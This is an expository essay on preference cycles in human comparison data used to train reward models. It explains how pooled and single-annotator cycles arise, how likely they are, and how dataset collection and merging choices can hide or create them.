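# Cycles in human preference data: pooled annotators, single annotators and incommensurability

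## What a preference cycle is and how one can arise in two ways

A preference cycle is a set of judgments in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785, and psychologists have looked for them in individual people since at least the 1960s. They now also matter to developers of language models, who train their models on large numbers of human comparisons between responses, because the usual way of learning from those comparisons cannot represent a cycle.

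A cycle in preference data can arise in two ways. Several people who each rank the options consistently may disagree in a way that makes the majority's preferences circular. This is a pooled cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle. Or one person may give circular answers, which is an individual cycle. The two can look identical in a dataset, although they mean different things.

### From comparisons to a reward model

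Developers collect these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then gather human judgments of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response one number, meant to be higher for responses people prefer. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

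The judgments come from annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits. An annotator typically sees one prompt with two responses and marks which response is better. Some developers use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. A task that doesn't allow "equal" or "neither" as an answer is called a forced choice. Lambert notes that developers often reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training, even when annotators can say how strongly they prefer a response.

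To turn winners and losers into numbers, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator picks A over B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.7 gives about 67%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

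Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice. Suppose A's score is 0.7 higher than B's. The penalty is about 0.40 if the annotator chose A and about 1.10 if the annotator chose B. The training program changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset.

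Now suppose that the judgments contain a cycle. Scores that matched it would have to satisfy both of these lines:

r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), and therefore r(A) > r(C)

r(C) > r(A), because C beats A

No three scores can reproduce a cycle among three responses. This does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, so a different formula would not help as long as each response gets one score and the better response must get the higher one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse. If every pair of responses has a majority winner and there is no pooled cycle, then some assignment of scores agrees with every majority. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so the natural way to look for cycles is to examine triples, which are sets of three responses to the same prompt,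 compared in all three pairs.

### What orderly preferences look like

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions of transitivity and completeness. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, so a cycle violates transitivity. They are complete if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between the two. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but does not regard them as equally bad, has incomplete preferences.

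A forced-choice annotation task makes everyone's answers look complete, because an annotator with no preference must still pick a side, and the dataset then records a preference the annotator may not have. A tie button helps only partly, since annotators would presumably use it both for "these are equally good" and for "I cannot rank these". Ordinary comparison tasks don't enforce transitivity, so an annotator can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and may never notice if the three comparisons come hours apart.

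### Three consistent annotators, one cycle

Suppose someone asks a language model whether they can stop taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes them dizzy. The model produces three responses. Response A is the kindest, B is the most accurate, and C is the shortest.

Three annotators compare responses A, B and C, and each cares about only one quality. Annotator 1 judges by kindness and ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst. Annotator 2 judges by accuracy and ranks them B, C, A. Annotator 3 judges by brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator answers all three pairwise comparisons according to their ranking.

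| Comparison | Annotator 1 (A, B, C) | Annotator 2 (B, C, A) | Annotator 3 (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

Nobody here contradicts themselves, but the last column is a cycle. The result doesn't depend on having exactly three people. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider a whole population of annotators with these same three rankings, and find that the majority preference is cyclic whenever less than half of the population holds each ranking. For example, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

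It is tempting to think that the annotators would have avoided this by giving scores instead of picking winners. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, have an example that shows otherwise. One person scores three responses 2, 1 and 3, another scores them 4, 6 and 5, and a third scores them 9, 8 and 7. Each person's preferences follow from numbers, so a separate reward model for each of them would work perfectly. Pooled, their choices form a cycle with two-thirds majorities all the way round. (The average scores are no help either, as all three responses average 5.)

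How a shared reward model ranks the three responses depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If the dataset holds equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score, and so predicts an even split on pairs where the annotators split two to one. If nobody compared A with C, the fit puts A about 0.7 above B and B about 0.7 above C. It then predicts that 80% of annotators would choose A over C, when in fact two-thirds would choose C. If the missing comparison is A with B instead, B gets the highest score. Pásztor and colleagues also point out that reward models are sensitive to the choice of pairs. As a result, a reward model can fit its training data very well even when the comparisons nobody collected would complete a cycle.

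### One annotator, the same cycle

A fourth annotator judges the same three responses alone. This annotator cares equally about kindness, accuracy and brevity, and in each comparison picks the response that is better on two of the three. A is kinder and shorter than B, so A wins. B is kinder and more accurate than C, so B wins. C is more accurate and shorter than A, so C wins. The annotator applied a sensible-looking rule correctly each time, but the three choices form a cycle.

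The one person's preferences in effect come from a vote among the three qualities, just as the pooled preferences came from a vote among the three annotators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a similar example to Condorcet's paradox. In it, a person chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and each time finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. In both examples, a different quality or pair of qualities decides each comparison.

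Without the annotators' names, the two datasets show the same winners, because the fourth annotator's answers and the majority column of the table are both A, B and C. The raw counts would still differ, since one person answering once per pair produces no minority votes. But if the developer put each comparison to the fourth annotator three times, and the annotator gave the opposite answer once on each pair, the counts would also match, at two to one for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory behind these training methods, reports a related result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify what hidden types of annotator a population contains, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

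The argument against single scores applies equally to both cycles, so someone who only wants a better training method has little need to distinguish them. This may be why research on training methods does not always do so. Munos and colleagues, for example, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Such a model can reproduce a cycle from either source, but it does not show which source the cycle came from. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns in the feedback of varied people, and cites together a classic study of individuals and the paper by Munos and colleagues, whose example with human judges is a pooled one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists cycles and disagreement among annotators as separate problems, but its explanation of cycles, that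 different attributes dominate different comparisons, covers only the fourth annotator's cycle and not the one that comes from pooling the first three.

Liu and colleagues, who also estimate how likely pooled cycles are, instead assume that every annotator has a strict ranking, which rules out individual cycles. They argue that nobody could align a model even with one person whose preferences were cyclic. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for a theorem about groups, but whether it is true of people is disputed. In the classic study, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) reported that people show consistent and predictable violations of transitivity under specified experimental conditions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence is still lacking. An apparent individual cycle in a dataset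 therefore needs checking before anyone builds on it.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Cycles are also of philosophical interest because they might show that some values have no common measure. Values are incommensurable if they lack a common measure on which amounts of each could be traded off; two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, stresses that incommensurability does not entail incomparability. For example, perhaps no unit measures both kindness and accuracy, but an accurate, slightly brusque reply about blood-pressure tablets is still plainly better than a warm one that gets the dose wrong. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to pairs of options that are incomparable in this sense.

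### Two questions about any cycle

Anyone who finds a cycle in preference data has to work out whose cycle it is and what it is evidence of. A single annotator may have given all three circular answers, or the cycle may appear only when several people's answers are combined. The three annotators' rankings may show only that people want different things from a medical answer. The fourth annotator's cycle has more possible explanations. It could come from a rule like the one above, careless clicking, arbitrary picks between responses that seemed equally good, or a change of standards partway through a long labelling session. It could perhaps also have something to do with incommensurable values. Knowing whose cycle it is shows which explanations are worth testing, but not which one is right.

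## How consistent annotators produce a cycle when their answers are pooled

A pooled cycle requires certain rankings in certain proportions, so disagreement alone does not produce one. Annotators can split on every pair of responses while their majority preferences still form an ordinary ranking. The chance of a cycle depends mainly on how many annotators judge each pair and how much they agree about quality.

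### The condition on the six rankings

An annotator who ranks three responses without ties has six possible rankings. Write p(ABC) for the share of annotators who rank A first, B second and C third, and likewise for the other five. Liu and colleagues give the exact condition. The majorities run in the circle A over B, B over C, C over A if and only if all three of these lines hold:

p(ABC) + p(CAB) + p(ACB) > 1/2, so A beats B

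p(ABC) + p(BCA) + p(BAC) > 1/2, so B beats C

p(BCA) + p(CAB) + p(CBA) > 1/2, so C beats A

If all three sums are below one half instead, the majorities run in the opposite circle.

The condition is easier to use once opposite rankings are cancelled. An annotator who ranks the responses A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A disagree on every pair, so adding both changes no majority's lead. Only the surplus of each ranking over its reverse matters. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, gives the resulting test and credits it to Nicholas Miller. A cycle exists exactly when the three surpluses in the table below have the same sign and none of them is as large as the other two combined. The numbers are for an invented group of 100 annotators.

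| Ranking | Annotators | Reverse ranking | Annotators | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | C, B, A | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 25 | A, C, B | 8 | 17 |
| C, A, B | 20 | B, A, C | 7 | 13 |

All three surpluses are positive, and the largest, 20, is smaller than 17 + 13. The group therefore has a cycle, in which A beats B by 58 to 42, B beats C by 62 to 38, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The cycle occurs even though a quarter of the annotators hold one of the reverse rankings, but a small change would remove it. Suppose six of the annotators who rank the responses B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Then A beats C by 51 to 49, and the majorities form the ranking A, B, C.

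A reward model still has to rank the original group's responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, B scores 52%, A scores 51.5% and C scores 46.5%. B ranks first, although 58 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

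The example with scores from Munos and colleagues is the smallest case of the same pattern, with every surplus equal to 1. They also describe a population with far less disagreement between groups. One third of the people firmly prefer B to A, one third firmly prefer A to C, and one third firmly prefer C to B. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs. The majorities still form a cycle, at two-thirds each, because on each pair one group votes as a block and the votes of the other two cancel out.

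### Pooling over responses

People are not the only thing a developer can pool over. In another example from Munos and colleagues, recast here with a single judge, one person gives nine responses the scores 1 to 9 and always prefers the higher score. Three language models each produce three of the nine responses, equally often:

- Model X produces the responses with scores 2, 4 and 9.
- Model Y produces those with scores 1, 6 and 8.
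- Model Z produces those with scores 3, 5 and 7.

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible match-ups. A leaderboard of models could therefore contain a cycle even if one perfectly consistent person judged every comparison. The same can happen when a leaderboard averages over prompts, if the judge ranks the models A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Comparing three fixed responses to the same prompt avoids both problems.

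### How often random rankings form a cycle

Each annotator can rank three responses in 6 ways, so three annotators can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Their pooled answers form a cycle when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three. This happens only if one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, or if the three hold the reverse of these rankings. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

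This percentage is a probability only if every annotator picks a ranking at random, independently of the others and of how good the responses are. Voting theorists call this assumption the impartial culture. Under this assumption, the chance of a cycle rises to 8.8% in a very large group, a figure that Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, take from earlier work. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, the chance would be 25%, because two of the eight outcomes are cyclic. Cycles are less likely than that because each annotator is consistent. An annotator who prefers A to B will prefer B to C only one time in three, since B is probably low in that annotator's ranking.

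Liu and colleagues get a similar number by instead drawing the six shares at random, with every combination equally likely. They find that about 6% of the combinations satisfy the condition for a cycle.

Four consistent annotators can't produce a cycle of three by majority vote, but they can produce a cycle of four. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle of three, which gives at most eight votes in total, while a majority on every pair would take nine. For a cycle of four, suppose the annotators rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, from best to worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one, while A ties with C and B ties with D. The rule that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three holds only when there are no ties, so it makes sense to check for cycles of four as well when each pair has an even number of annotators.

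### More responses, more cycles

A language model can generate any number of responses to a prompt, and each extra response creates new triples that could form a cycle. In a paper accepted by the Annals of Statistics, Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators and random rankings, the probability of a cycle in the pooled preferences approaches one as the number of responses grows.

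For three annotators the argument is short. Divide n responses into separate groups of three and ignore any left over. Each group has a 17/18 chance of containing no cycle. The groups share no responses, so their chances are independent, and

P(no cycle anywhere) ≤ (17/18)^k, where k is the number of groups.

With 30 responses the chance of a cycle is at least 43%, and with 100 responses it is at least 84%. The true chances are higher, because the calculation uses only some of the possible triples. With 30 responses, it uses ten of the 4,060. On average, about 226 of the 4,060 would be cyclic.

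No reward model can match every majority when the pooled answers contain a cycle. The theorem therefore implies that, if its assumptions hold and there are enough responses, any reward model will almost certainly fail to match at least one majority.

One of those assumptions is that every annotator has a strict ranking, so the theorem doesn't show how often individual annotators contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues add that real people are not perfectly rational, and that this strengthens the case for abandoning reward models. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument about individual cycles, which their proof does not support.

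### When some responses are better

If rankings are random, no response is better than any other on average. This is false when, for example, one response to a prompt about blood-pressure tablets gives the right dose and another gives the wrong one. Independent random rankings therefore overstate disagreement when people broadly agree about quality.

Liu and colleagues relax the assumption with what they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a top response with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. The chance of a cycle still tends to one as the number of responses grows, provided all the weights stay within fixed limits. But the guarantee becomes very weak. If the largest weight can be three times the smallest, their formula for three annotators guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle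 only once there are about 330,000 responses.

The guarantee is much looser than it needs to be, and for a single triple one can work out the exact chance. If the three responses have weights a, b and c, multiplying out the probabilities for three annotators gives

P(cycle) = 12(abc)² / [(a + b + c)³ (a + b)(b + c)(c + a)]

With equal weights, the chance of a cycle in a panel of three is again 5.6%. It falls to 2.5% with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and to 0.8% with weights of 9, 3 and 1. In the last case, an annotator has a 75% chance of preferring A to B, a 75% chance of preferring B to C, and a 90% chance of preferring A to C. Moderate agreement about quality thus makes cycles several times rarer.

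### A cyclic panel from a population without a cycle

In the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is a/(a + b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with r(A) equal to the logarithm of a. One set of scores therefore describes the pairwise choices of the theorem's population perfectly, so those choices contain no cycle. Cycles appear because only a few annotators are drawn from that population. Liu and colleagues hold the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows, and they leave open what happens when both grow. Their result is a good reason to expect cycles in the majority verdicts of small panels, but a much weaker reason to think that the public's preferences are cyclic.

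For three responses and a very large sample of annotators, Tsetlin and colleagues prove that no mix of rankings gives a higher chance of a cycle than random rankings, unless the population itself has a cycle. If the population has no cycle and its members are not evenly split on all three pairs, the chance goes to zero as the sample grows. List shows that even slight departures from random rankings can be enough to make the chance go to zero, and suggests why such departures might be common. If one option is correct and each person is even slightly more likely to favor it, the correct option becomes more likely to win all its pairwise votes as the group grows. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the chance of a cycle among 101 annotators is already below one in a million.

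Small samples have no such protection, as an example from Tsetlin and colleagues shows. Suppose that 50.2% of a population ranks the responses A, B, C, and that the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B. About three-quarters of the population prefers A to B, about three-quarters prefers B to C, and a bare majority prefers A to C. The population has no cycle, but a random panel of 101 people will have one about 48% of the time, because most of the panel will happen to prefer C to A. If one of the three majorities in a cycle is narrow, the cycle may well disappear when more people judge that pair.

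### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a kind of disagreement that cannot produce a majority cycle. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each person has a favorite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked.

Suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ only in length. Some annotators want brevity and others want detail. Those who like the short response best prefer medium to long, and those who like the long response best prefer medium to short, so nobody ranks medium last. This rules out two of the six possible rankings: short > long > medium and long > short > medium.

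A cycle needs three positive surpluses or three negative ones, and neither is possible here. No annotator holds the ranking short, long, medium, so the surplus of its reverse (medium, long, short) cannot be negative. No annotator holds long, short, medium either, so that ranking's surplus cannot be positive. This is true however many annotators there are and however they divide among the four remaining rankings. The three annotators who judged by kindness, accuracy and brevity could form a cycle because each response was somebody's last choice. No arrangement of those responses along a line would have made all three annotators' preferences single-peaked.

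Large groups rarely have perfectly single-peaked preferences. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) describes a simulation in which Niemi found that a larger share of single-peaked rankings made a transitive group ordering more likely.

How much it helps depends on the size of the group. Suppose that 80% of a population divides equally among the four single-peaked rankings, and each of the other two rankings is held by 10%. In the population as a whole, the medium response beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so there is no cycle. But three annotators drawn at random from this population will form a cycle 4.8% of the time, barely less than the 5.6% for random rankings.

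### Cycles in elections

The broadest evidence on real pooled cycles comes from politics. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. An average of about 1,730 respondents per election rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted each person's ratings into a ranking and then compared the options pair by pair.

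In the 212 parliamentary elections, they found no case in which a cycle left the country without an overall majority winner. In the 41 presidential elections they found one, in Peru in 2011, but it was not robust. When they repeatedly resampled the Peruvian respondents, 73.9% of the samples gave an ordinary ranking, and when they reweighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle vanished. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those below the winner, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099 sets, or 0.06%. Random rankings would have produced cycles in about 710 sets, or 8.8%.

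A ranking built from one person's ratings cannot be cyclic, so this study, like the theorem of Liu and colleagues, concerns only pooled cycles. Pooled cycles seem to occur occasionally in national politics. Barbaro and Kurella identify two elections from earlier research that probably had one, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016.

Pairwise results can be close without producing a cycle. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the conservative VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. Voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last preferred the trailing party in both contests, but only 50 of the 938 respondents chose that ranking. The ranking is not single-peaked, because D66 sits between the other two parties on the left-right scale, and about 80% of respondents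 had single-peaked preferences over the three.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the scarcity of cycles to this kind of structure. In the elections they studied, people gave lower ratings to parties that were further from them ideologically. The structure can have more than one dimension. In 83% of the elections, the ratings took two or three dimensions to describe, and cycles were still almost absent.

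### How annotators differ from voters

Annotators probably resemble these voters most when a task has a right answer, or when one quality such as length or caution accounts for most of the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual methods, which treat disagreement as noise around a shared judgment, have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Telling annotators in written guidelines which quality comes first should also make cycles rarer.

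Other features of annotation make cycles more likely. Annotators have to trade off qualities such as kindness, accuracy and brevity, and their views on how to do so don't line up along anything like a left-right scale. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each in many paraphrases. Annotators have only slight and idiosyncratic preferences between paraphrases, so their rankings of them may be close to random. Cycles among paraphrases could then be about as common as the impartial culture predicts, but they would reveal very little about anyone's values.

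The largest difference is probably the number of people. The election surveys averaged well over a thousand respondents, while a developer may have only three annotators per pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers also replace split votes with the majority's verdict before training. The training data then doesn't distinguish a cycle based on two-to-one votes from one based on unanimous votes.

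The election figure of 0.06% is therefore too low a baseline for small panels. Suppose three consistent annotators judge every pair in each of 1,000 triples, and the responses in each triple have weights of 4, 2 and 1. About 25 of the triples will contain a pooled cycle, even though the population the annotators come from has none.

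## Checking whether a dataset could show either kind of cycle

Many preference datasets cannot contain a cycle, whatever their annotators think, because of how the developer collected or stored the answers. Finding no cycles in such a dataset is not evidence that people's preferences are orderly. The first practical step is therefore to answer seven questions about the collection:

1. Did annotators compare three or more responses to the same prompt, in all pairs?
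2. Does the dataset keep an identifier for each annotator?
3. Did the same person judge all three pairs of a triple?
4. Did annotators choose between two responses, rank several, or rate each one?
5. Did anyone judge the same pair twice?
6. Could annotators answer "no preference"?
7. Did the developer merge or filter the answers before release?

The data file alone may not be enough to answer these questions. Developers sometimes turn rankings into pairs of winners and losers, which look the same as pairwise choices, so checking usually requires reading the paper that describes how the data were collected.

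### Complete triples

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset from NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each of its more than 40,000 samples, but each sample has only two responses, so adding more annotators would not make a cycle possible.

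*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a large set of preferences between long answers, points out that three responses to a prompt are necessary but not sufficient to show a cycle. Annotators must also have compared all three pairs. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), 95.8% of the 2,243 prompts have exactly one accepted response, usually paired with two or three rejected ones. No pair contains two rejected responses, so these prompts have no complete triple.

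The number of pairs and prompts in a dataset can sometimes limit how many prompts could contain a cycle. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. A complete triple takes three pairs. Since every prompt has at least one pair, at most 2,569 prompts can have three, so more than half of the prompts cannot contain a cycle. Finding out how many of the others could requires counting the pairs for each prompt in the file.

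The cycle rate also depends on which triples are counted. If B beats both A and C, the comparison between A and C cannot complete a cycle, and *LFQA-HP-1M* classes the triple as not testable. Leaving such triples out raises the cycle rate. If every choice were made by coin toss, 25% of all triples would be cyclic, but the rate would be 50% among triples in which two choices already form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same behavior.

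### Who judged each pair

An individual cycle is recognizable only if the dataset shows that one person gave all three answers, so each annotator needs an identifier that stays the same across comparisons. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a dataset of designers' judgments of app screens, every label has an annotator identifier.

Annotator identifiers are of little use if the developer spread the pairs among many people. If 40 annotators receive comparisons at random, the chance that the same person gets all three pairs of a given triple is 1 in 1,600.

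When a different person judges each pair, cycles can be common even if everyone has a consistent ranking. Suppose first that the rankings are random. Each answer is then an independent coin toss, and 25% of triples come out cyclic. The figure was 5.6% for three annotators who each judged all three pairs and decided by majority. Now suppose there is some agreement about quality, with the weights of 4, 2 and 1 used earlier. The chance that the three answers form a cycle is

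(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) = 17.8%

With a panel of three judging every pair, the figure was 2.5%. When a different annotator judges each pair in a triple, the annotators' individual consistency no longer constrains the result. A cycle found this way counts as pooled, but barely, because each "majority" is a single vote.

Researchers can also create this situation by discarding annotations. MultiPref has four annotations per pair, from a pool of 227 annotators. *ResponseRank* kept one of the four at random for its training set, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. A search for cycles should use all four annotations from the original dataset.

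### One label per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) study datasets in which every pair of responses has exactly one label. They allow different annotators to label different pairs, and one annotator's labels to be cyclic. Their example dataset has three comparisons, A over B, B over C and C over A, which form a cycle even though each pair has only one label. One annotator may have given all three labels, or three annotators may have given one each.

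Single labels have an advantage for training. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the labels form a ranking, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers it, and that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score.

The guarantee can fail when each pair has several labels. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49. But B beats a randomly drawn rival 74.5% of the time and A only 51%, so an ordinary fit puts B first. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which puts A first. It's debatable whether that is an improvement, since 49 of the 100 annotators rank A last and none ranks B last.

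The theorem is about agreement with the labels, which may not match the population. If the developer asks one person from this group to choose between A and B, there is a 49% chance that the label will favor B. The fit will then reproduce an answer that most of the group would reject.

A single labeler's ranking in the data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, cannot contain a cycle, although Xiao and colleagues treat the model as a case where cycles could arise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, shows the screen on which a labeler sorted four to nine responses to a prompt into ranks from best to worst. Xiao and colleagues know of no rule that labelers had to give a strict ranking, and the instructions did encourage ties between responses of similar quality, but a ranking with ties still cannot contain a cycle.

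### Rankings, ratings and favorites

A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs and 84 triples, and none of the triples can be cyclic. If the labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A is above C, and the labeler is never asked to compare A with C separately.

A ranking can conceal a cycle like the one formed by the fourth annotator's choices in the blood-pressure example. On a ranking screen, that annotator has to put something first. If they settle on A, B, C, the dataset will record that they prefer A to C, although they would choose C if they saw only those two.

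Giving each response a single overall rating also rules out individual cycles, because three numbers always have an order. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,500 participants talked to language models and rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because ratings can be converted to rankings but not the reverse, which is an advantage for studying how strongly people feel.

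Ratings and rankings can still reveal pooled cycles if several people judge the same responses. One can turn each person's ratings into a ranking and count the majority for each pair of responses, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters. This doesn't work for PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person rated each set of responses. Comparing PRISM's 21 models across all participants would not help either, because that pools prompts as well as people.

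*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) comes closer. It collected 25 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts. Fifteen responses make 455 triples per prompt. Checking them for pooled cycles in this way would require knowing which ratings came from the same person. The short scale would also produce many ties, since anyone who rated all 15 responses would have to give equal ratings in at least 15 of the 105 pairs.

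Some developers ask annotators only for their favorite response. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, each annotator picked one response out of four. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 10 people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset keeps their answers separate. These features seem useful for finding pooled cycles, but each annotator's choice gives only three comparisons, between the favorite and each of the other responses. It doesn't show how the annotator would compare those other responses with each other.

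Pooling the favorites does not supply the missing comparisons. Only annotators whose favorite is A or B provide a comparison between A and B, so A wins whenever more people chose A than B. The pooled comparisons therefore rank the options by their number of first choices and can't be cyclic. In the earlier population, 40% put A first, 35% B and 25% C, and C beat A by 60 to 40. First choices put A ahead of C by 40 to 25, so the pooled data don't show the cycle.

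### Repeats, positions and ties

If no annotator judged the same pair twice, we can't directly tell a considered answer from a slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They made the same choice as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

The sample is small, but we can work out what such a figure would imply about cycles. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking and departs from it at random in 20% of their answers. Two answers to the same pair will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If this person judges each pair in a triple once, the three answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. A dataset without repeats could therefore contain many individual cycles from people whose underlying preferences have none.

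Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, and they report systematic inconsistency in PRISM and other data. They list what a dataset needs for checking this, including repeated items across sessions, equivalent items in different wording, and random order of presentation. Random order matters particularly for cycles, because an annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will produce a perfect cycle if A appears to the left of B, then B to the left of C, then C to the left of A. Repeating the comparisons will produce the same cycle unless the responses switch sides.

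Single annotators also produce more cycles when they can't answer "no preference". Someone who has no preference among three responses and picks arbitrarily for each pair will give circular answers 25% of the time. The rate is the same for someone who can't separate A from B or B from C but prefers A to C. With a tie button, both people could have answered accurately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants answer "about the same". HelpSteer3-Preference offered six degrees of preference with no midpoint, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid.

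Even if annotators could report ties, the developer may have broken them later. Xiao and colleagues assume strict preferences for simplicity and say that one can break ties arbitrarily. Doing so in a real dataset would create cycles in the same way as a forced choice.

### Merging and filtering

More than 13,500 volunteers helped to build the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset. Several volunteers ranked the replies to a message, but the released rank of each reply combines their rankings (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The paper used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman. The procedure, described in an appendix, lists the pairwise results from strongest to weakest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any result that would close a cycle.

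Applied to the invented group of 100 annotators from the previous section, the rule works as follows:

- B beats C by 62 to 38, so the program accepts B over C.
- A beats B by 58 to 42, so it accepts A over B.
- C beats A by 55 to 45, but this would close a cycle, so the program skips it.

The merged ranking is A, B, C. Converting it back into pairs puts A above C, although 55 of the 100 annotators preferred C. No analysis of the merged ranking could recover the cycle.

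Merging the annotations for each pair separately loses less information. MultiPref's official labels, for instance, are majority votes on individual pairs. A pooled cycle would still appear in these labels, but they omit the vote counts that the statistical tests for pooled cycles need.

Averaging annotators' scores can be worse than taking a majority vote, because it can erase the majority's preference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators' answers became scores from −3 to 3, without a zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the sample if those still differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. If the three scores split two to one, scores on opposite sides differ by at least two points, so the sample survives only if all three are 1 or −1. The average is then one third in one direction, which rounds to zero. Every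 two-to-one split among the three scores therefore becomes a tie or is discarded.

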